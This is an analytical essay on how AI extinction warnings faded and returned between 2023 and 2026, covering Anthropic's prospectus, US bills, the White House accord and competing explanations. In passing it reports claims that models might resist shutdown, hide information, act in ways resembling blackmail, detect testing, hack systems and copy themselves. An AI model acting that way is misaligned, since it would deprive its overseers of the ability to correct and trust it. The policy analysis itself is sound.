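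Experts in the same report suspected that the companies wanted to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight. The midterm elections were weeks away. Warning that a product might end the world also implies that it is very powerful, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

The suspicion is reasonable for the chief executives' essays and speeches, but it does not explain Coxon well, since he had given up his shares, or DeepMind's researchers, since Google was already a public company. The publicity also carried a risk for Anthropic. David Sacks, who now led the president's council of science advisers, wanted the company to suspend its share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Sacks evidently did not believe the claims, since he dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

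### Anthropic's prospectus

Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how lawyers would describe the end of civilisation in a share offering. Later that month, Reuters saw one answer in a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the offering to investors.

Anthropic warned in the draft that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its own models might resist being shut down, hide information, or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". It also said that it could not fully assess the safety of its models, because they might recognise when they are being tested. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body concerned risks, compared with 48 about the business.

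Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October and kept the phrase about existential risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* presents the phrase as a warning about Anthropic's own technology. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, another Associated Press report, says more cautiously that the filing describes concerns that advanced AI systems in general could pose such risks if people develop and operate them without enough safeguards and oversight. According to the filing, the risk is greater if people misuse the systems or turn them into weapons, or if the systems operate with a high degree of autonomy.

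Much of the section describes danger as a threat to the company. For example, the filing says that Anthropic's models might develop too quickly for the company to put proper safeguards in place, and that this could lead to regulation, damage its reputation and "adversely affect our business". This focus is normal in a document meant to tell investors how they might lose money, but it is strangely narrow when the danger is to everyone.

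thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and thought it played down the danger "quite a lot". He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. The wording is certainly milder than Hubinger's, and milder than Amodei's in January.

Opinions differ on how much a warning in a prospectus reveals. The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with few consequences, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement of what a company's managers believe could go wrong. Investors can sue if it misleads them. However, the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. The filing is therefore good evidence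 that Anthropic's managers considered existential risk too serious to leave out, but it doesn't show whether they would put the chance at 1% or 25%.

thezvi's summary points to a larger problem for Amodei's September essay. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in the filing that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow down on its own. In the essay, Amodei had written that companies should pursue this kind of self-improvement "very carefully, if at all". Both documents may be sincere, since Amodei's plan depended on other companies slowing down too. But until they agreed, Anthropic was telling investors that its business relied on the very process that frightened its chief executive.

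### Congress and California

Coxon's post alarmed politicians in both parties within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said the AI companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu again asked for a law requiring a way to shut models down. Ted Cruz, who had condemned "so-called 'safety' standards" the year before, told reporters that the risk was "scary as hell" and that some guardrails were necessary.

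Several bills were in preparation. Cruz was working on a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a major reason for the bill, and that no other safety bill had a realistic chance before the midterm elections. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, promoted the FRONTIER Act, which would create oversight of advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, with a bill to ban developing superintelligence until a federal regulator set safety rules. He also invited senators to a closed briefing with Hinton.

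Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. Some House Democrats were planning a select committee on AI, with the power to summon witnesses, if they won the chamber in November.

California acted faster, with Governor Newsom signing two bills on outside checks, which SB 53 had not required. Under SB 813, the state will designate independent organisations by January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither bill contains the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

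### Trump and the White House accord

Trump did not want a slowdown. He called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and answered Amodei's essay with "whoever wins AI wins". But on 13 September he acknowledged that some regulation was necessary.

China's leaders did not welcome the essay either, although Xi Jinping had spoken in July of the need to stop AI from evading human control. According to Alberto, Xi replied that Amodei was using a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry, with some grounds, since the plan depended partly on denying China advanced chips. Later in September, the White House nevertheless set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. The hotline might stop either government from mistaking a runaway AI agent from the other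 country for a deliberate attack, though it cannot prevent a loss of control.

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six as Sundar Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Jensen Huang and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Nadella and Bezos attended but did not sign.

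In the accord, the companies promise four layers of control:

- systems to monitor what their models can do and whether they are aligned, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

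*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's one-page text. None of the quoted passages mention extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. Two government documents from 2023 described such dangers more directly.

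| | Biden's order 14110, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats |
| Human control | Models that evade "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Models must not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" |
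| Companies' duties | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | None | Set up the four layers of control |
| Legal force | Binding until January 2025 | None | None |

The accord still goes further than the Trump administration had gone before. The 2025 Action Plan mentioned malicious behaviour only in foreign AI systems, whereas the accord calls for American companies to check the alignment of their own. The phrase about hacking "in unintended ways" describes what happened in July, so the accord addresses a form of misalignment, though a much smaller one than the one Hubinger described.

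The mild wording probably made signing easier. Even Huang and Zuckerberg, who had not joined the warnings of 2023, could accept a promise to audit their models.

The promises have large gaps. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. The promises also do not require auditors to have the permanent, employee-like access that Amodei wanted. The quoted text contains nothing like the Seoul summit promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company could not reduce. The text does say that turning these steps into law "may make sense" in time.

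On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and asked officials to propose a definition within 60 days. Searches for superintelligence in American government documents will now also return routine notices about ordinary software.

### October to December

On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that technology leaders expected a Democratic Congress after the elections and were preparing for it, even though the White House had welcomed them warmly.

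Discussion continued after the elections. thezvi's round-up of 26 November reports that senators were calling for action on AI, and that the country now had the national policy on screening synthetic DNA orders that the Action Plan had promised in 2025. The calls for action suggest that the bill Cruz and Klobuchar were drafting in September had not become law. OpenAI published figures on how well its models predicted text over successive rounds of training, and proposed that other companies do the same so that everyone could see how fast the field was progressing. It also released two more models.

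At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI, and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. In January Amodei had wanted little more than disclosure unless stronger evidence of danger appeared, and by November he evidently thought it had.

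He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever stopped believing that.

The essay also suggests why he has been reluctant to give a p(doom). He objected to the idea that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought the danger depended on how people built and governed the technology, and that the right choices could make the risks very small. He had a good point about fixed odds, but a forecaster can still estimate how likely people are to make the right choices, as Hubinger had done when he gave his figure.

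Amodei wrote that the White House accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the accord and set deadlines, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December, the companies were to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they were to have minimum standards for those controls and would "aim to" have a board committee meet to review their compliance. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, gives no date for publishing the auditors' findings.

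## Explanations of the retreat

Any explanation of why extinction warnings faded in 2024 and 2025 also has to account for their return in 2026, when Trump was still president, China was still a rival, and two leading laboratories were about to sell shares. Commentators have proposed at least seven causes. Several could be true together, but they lead to different predictions about who would have changed their tone and when.

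| Proposed cause | When the change should come | Who should change |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's return | After November 2024 | American officials, companies that want their favour, and allied governments |
| Competition with China | Gradually, then sharply after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 | Officials and companies in countries that fear falling behind |
| Binding rules | When a government proposes a law with real penalties | Companies that the law would cover |
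| Investors and revenue | As sales grow, and before a company raises money | Executives, but not academics |
| Backlash against exaggerated alarm | After the alarm of 2023 | Politicians who had listened to the warnings |
| Sincere change of mind | As people gain experience with new models | Anyone who follows the evidence, including independent researchers |
| Fear of public hostility | After public opinion turns against AI | Executives who need customers and political goodwill |

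### What happened before Trump's return

Kraus considers the Trump administration the main cause of the shift among democratic governments, and much of the record supports him. Under Biden, the United States had led much of the international work on AI risk. It introduced the first major United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI, which 193 countries supported, and the G7's code of conduct drew heavily on promises companies had made to the White House. This work lost priority in 2025. Trump also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes hurt American companies, so allied leaders had a reason to avoid a quarrel over AI.

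But a cause has to come before its effect, and two important decisions came before Trump won the election in November 2024.

France made the first retreat in late 2023, when it reversed its position on general-purpose models and joined Germany and Italy in calling for self-regulation. The three governments said in a joint paper that this would let European companies "emerge and carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". In October 2023, Biden had ordered American developers to report to the government, so France was moving away from American policy. Kraus points instead to the interests of the French AI company Mistral, which had raised €105 million that June.

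The other decision was Newsom's veto of SB 1047, five weeks before the election. Newsom is a Democrat, and Biden was still president.

French politicians are unlikely to have retreated because they expected Trump to win, since his victory was still a year away. That explanation is more plausible for California, but Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state might need its own law if Congress failed to act, which does not sound like deference to a future Republican government.

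The test rules out Trump's return as the whole cause, but it doesn't measure how much he added. It is also weak evidence of what policymakers believed. France signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, in the same autumn that it opposed strict rules. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. France resisted binding rules before its language softened, when the organisers of the Paris summit dropped "safety" from the event's name.

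Trump's return to office explains more of what happened in 2025, including the end of Biden's reporting rules and Vance's speech in Paris. It may also have influenced Altman, who told a Republican committee chairman that prior approval would be "disastrous". It does not explain why the heads of three laboratories supported slower development in 2026, even though Trump had called talk of risks to humanity a hoax.

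### The race with China

DeepSeek's R1 caused record losses in Nvidia shares, and an influential Trump donor called the model "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that set off the space race. R1 appeared weeks before the Paris summit and a few months before Altman told senators that rules could let foreign competitors take the market.

Talk of a race began before R1, however. Kraus notes that American searches for "AI race" rose after ChatGPT's release in 2022. In autumn 2024, a US government commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that could outperform the best human minds at every task. R1 made an existing argument more persuasive, but it came too late to explain Altman's optimism in November 2023, OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 or the Paris summit's new name.

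European governments feared falling behind the United States as well as China. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Kraus, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance in 2025 and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

Amodei worried about China at least as much as Altman did, but he kept warning about the danger from AI. Beall, the former Pentagon official, told Congress in a single statement both that America had to beat China and that nobody could win a race to superintelligence. Competition with China therefore better explains why people rejected certain remedies than why they stopped mentioning the danger.

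### Rules and money

In 2023 Altman called for licensing systems that he thought might be a long way off. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed audits and penalties much sooner. This is what one would expect if companies like regulation better in principle than in practice. It also explains why Hinton and Bengio, who had no model to license, did not retreat.

Anthropic fits this explanation less well, because it cautiously favoured the amended SB 1047, supported SB 53, and then called for further regulation. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government regulate AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release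 if the tests showed an unacceptable risk.

Amodei also explained why Anthropic had asked mainly for transparency until then. He argued that a law written before the dangers were clear might impose pointless duties and miss the real risks, and that few policymakers would have accepted anything stronger. This explanation suits a company that avoided strict rules for three years, but it is consistent with his doubts about parts of SB 1047 in 2024. When stricter regulation became more likely in 2026, he asked for more regulation.

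Financial motives are harder to test because they can push executives towards either alarm or reassurance. Jensen Huang complained that AI sceptics were "scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would improve it, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), by contrast, describes the executives' message as effective for raising funds but frightening to consumers. If investors reward both alarm and reassurance, wanting their money cannot explain why an executive chose one over the other.

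The timing of revenue fits the retreat. Kraus reports that by mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue and Anthropic was reportedly earning over $333 million a month. A company with that many customers has more reason to sound dependable than a research laboratory does. But Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, as Anthropic's share sale approached, when an executive guided only by investors would have had the most reason to be reassuring.

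### The backlash against alarm

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the AI Panic newsletter, blames the retreat on the people who gave the warnings. In her Techdirt article *2024*, she argues that they frightened politicians into supporting strict rules, and that those who listened later regretted it. In her view, the proposed laws were vague and ignored costs.

Her main examples are the AI Act and SB 1047. Gabriele Mazzini, the AI Act's lead author, said that the regulatory bar "maybe has been set too high", and academics and start-ups united against SB 1047. She also lists proposals that would have banned models already in use. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, once proposed banning open models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in SB 1047. Meta's Llama 2 exceeded the proposed limit.

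The timing is consistent with this explanation, and so are some of the reasons politicians gave. Newsom asked for evidence, and in December 2024 a bipartisan House task force wrote that Congress should not burden developers without "clear, demonstrable risk". Amodei, who shared the fears that Weiss-Blatt attacks, also complained in January 2026 about sensational voices and extreme demands.

Her examples prove less than she claims. Mazzini was worried about legal uncertainty for European companies under a law that mostly covers ordinary uses of AI. A low computing threshold is a precaution, so Llama 2's doing no great harm shows that the ban would have been wasteful, but not that later models are safe. Few lawmakers are known to have believed the warnings and then regretted it. A year after California's legislature passed SB 1047, it passed SB 53, which describes loss of control more explicitly.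 The backlash may have strengthened people who were already sceptical more than it converted those who were worried.

### A sincere change of mind

By late 2023 millions of people were using ChatGPT and nothing terrible had happened. This might reasonably have reassured people who had feared AI in the abstract. Altman is the most likely example, since he said that November that he did not expect humanity to go extinct.

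If experience with AI models had caused the retreat, people without a commercial interest in AI should have become less worried too. AI Impacts found no fall in researchers' estimates of the risk between October 2023 and December 2024, and Hinton said in 2025 that he had probably become more worried. Altman gave the Senate a reason to distrust regulation rather than a finding about AI. A chatbot's good behavior is also weak evidence that superintelligence would be safe, because the fear is about systems that people could no longer correct.

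Events in 2026 made some people more concerned about AI. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic's Mythos model had helped to make AI's risks "undeniable", and by September he was citing the attack on Hugging Face as a reason to slow down.

### Softer warnings about jobs

Executives' warnings about unemployment are a better test of whether they follow the evidence than their warnings about extinction, because statisticians publish new unemployment figures every month. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years, and in January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans".

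On 5 May 2026, on stage with Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, Amodei appealed instead to the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use (Fortune, 2026). He argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, workers will spend all their time on the other 10% and produce about ten times as much.

Altman followed later that month, telling a banking conference that he did not expect the "jobs apocalypse" some AI companies talked about, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI’s Altman says AI unlikely to lead to ‘jobs apocalypse’* (2026), a Reuters report. But he defended having raised the risk and said it might still happen.

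Amodei's softer tone did not last. In his June essay he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom", but wrote that AI might well cause lasting job losses and that these "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". He suggested wage insurance and, if the losses were large, a universal basic income.

In *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, the economist David Autor offered two explanations for the industry's change of tone. Executives may have noticed that the labour market was not collapsing as they had expected, or they may have realised that predicting a collapse was "simply bad business".

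The labour figures give them an honest reason. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an analysis by Peter McCrory, who holds that post. American unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. However, McCrory found weaker hiring of young people in the most exposed jobs. In one survey of chief executives, the share who thought AI investment would lead to significant staff cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Many of them presumably do not sell AI, so they had less reason to present it favourably.

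The timing suggests that public relations also mattered. In March 2026, several AI executives privately told Axios they were nervous that public hostility could fuel a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election. An NBC News poll had found that only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. But on 23 April, after the attack on Altman's home, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) found no sign that public scepticism was changing what executives said. Altman called Amodei's latest warning "fear-based marketing".

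Amodei changed his tone less than two weeks later, too soon for the labour statistics to have changed much. The statistics made a calmer message credible, but they probably don't explain its timing. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* pointed to consumers' growing dislike of AI and to expected share sales by OpenAI and Anthropic.

Public hostility to AI does not explain the earlier retreat from extinction warnings, because executives toned them down while Americans' attitudes were improving. The annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years before they worsened in 2026.

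The two kinds of warning then moved in opposite directions. In May 2026 executives sounded calmer about jobs, and by September the same men wanted to slow AI down. They faced the same investors and an equally suspicious public in both months, but the evidence on the two risks differed. Unemployment had stayed low, while AI agents had broken into real companies. The executives' own employees also put more pressure on them over the summer.

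### Was it always marketing?

Some critics reject the idea of a retreat from sincere extinction warnings because they think the warnings were a commercial strategy from the start. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making. In 1953, he writes, tobacco executives met in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, and other industries copied them. He argues that AI companies found a new method, which was to draw attention away from present harms by talking about enormous future ones.

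He offers three pieces of evidence:

- Before 2023, American and European policy documents on AI risk dealt with proven problems such as discrimination and did not mention the collapse of society.
- Musk and other executives who signed the pause letter did not pause.
- In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

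Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on this in a secret meeting and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked. He has no document or witness showing such an intention. The signatories of the pause letter had asked for a joint pause and had not promised to stop alone. Von der Leyen could have favoured lighter rules for the same reasons as France.

Weiss-Blatt, who dislikes extinction talk as much as he does, believes it had the opposite effect on the same law. She credits Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute with persuading the EU to include general-purpose models in the AI Act, which would mean that the supposed strategy brought the companies more regulation.

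Garrison Lovely, the journalist who compiled executives' remarks about extinction, disputed the theory that fear of extinction served the large technology companies. He pointed out that most of their leaders had played down the danger, though they should have spread the fear most if it helped their companies.

This is a good answer to claims about the whole industry, but it applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic, young companies that needed money and engineers. A reputation for building something dangerously powerful might have helped them attract both. Critics on the right made a narrower version of the charge in 2026, when the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* claimed that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

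The history of the warnings counts against the claim that they were always advertising. Altman described the danger in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Hinton left Google to speak about it. If the warnings were advertising, it is also odd that Altman toned them down in the years when OpenAI was raising the most money. A critic can answer that he no longer needed them by then. But if both warnings and silence count as proof of a commercial motive, what executives say can't test the theory. Testing it would take internal documents that show them planning to use a fear they did not share.

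### The distraction argument

Even sincere warnings of extinction could draw attention away from present harms. In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the reasoning so that they could check each part. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

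- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation
- it lets companies turn public discussion towards the future
- it leads politicians to write laws about future AI

A second premise says that anything with these effects distracts people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues examined claims that talk of extinction attracts investment in AI, gives executives influence over policy, and occupies lawmakers. For each, they asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract from AI's present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by minimising risks. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed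 several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

They also deny that attention is a fixed quantity, since a rule that makes companies test their models can help with both kinds of harm. They accept that some choices involve a trade-off. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do little to prevent a takeover. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported". Their case is weakest where it relies on Newsom, because one governor's choices cannot show what happened to legislation elsewhere.

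Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants at random into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone would not affect the result. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years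 and how much it would matter.

On a five-point scale, the frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the third experiment, every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

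In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one AI danger at a time. But participants read a few headlines once and could rate every danger highly without giving anything up, while a minister with a fixed budget has to choose which dangers to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike AI, similarly says that the findings are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to institutions, funding and regulators' attention.

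In 2025, Britain's AI institute dropped bias from its work but continued to study whether models could copy themselves. This looks like the trade-off critics had feared, but talk of extinction is an unlikely cause, because the British government was saying less about extinction when it made the change than it had in 2023.
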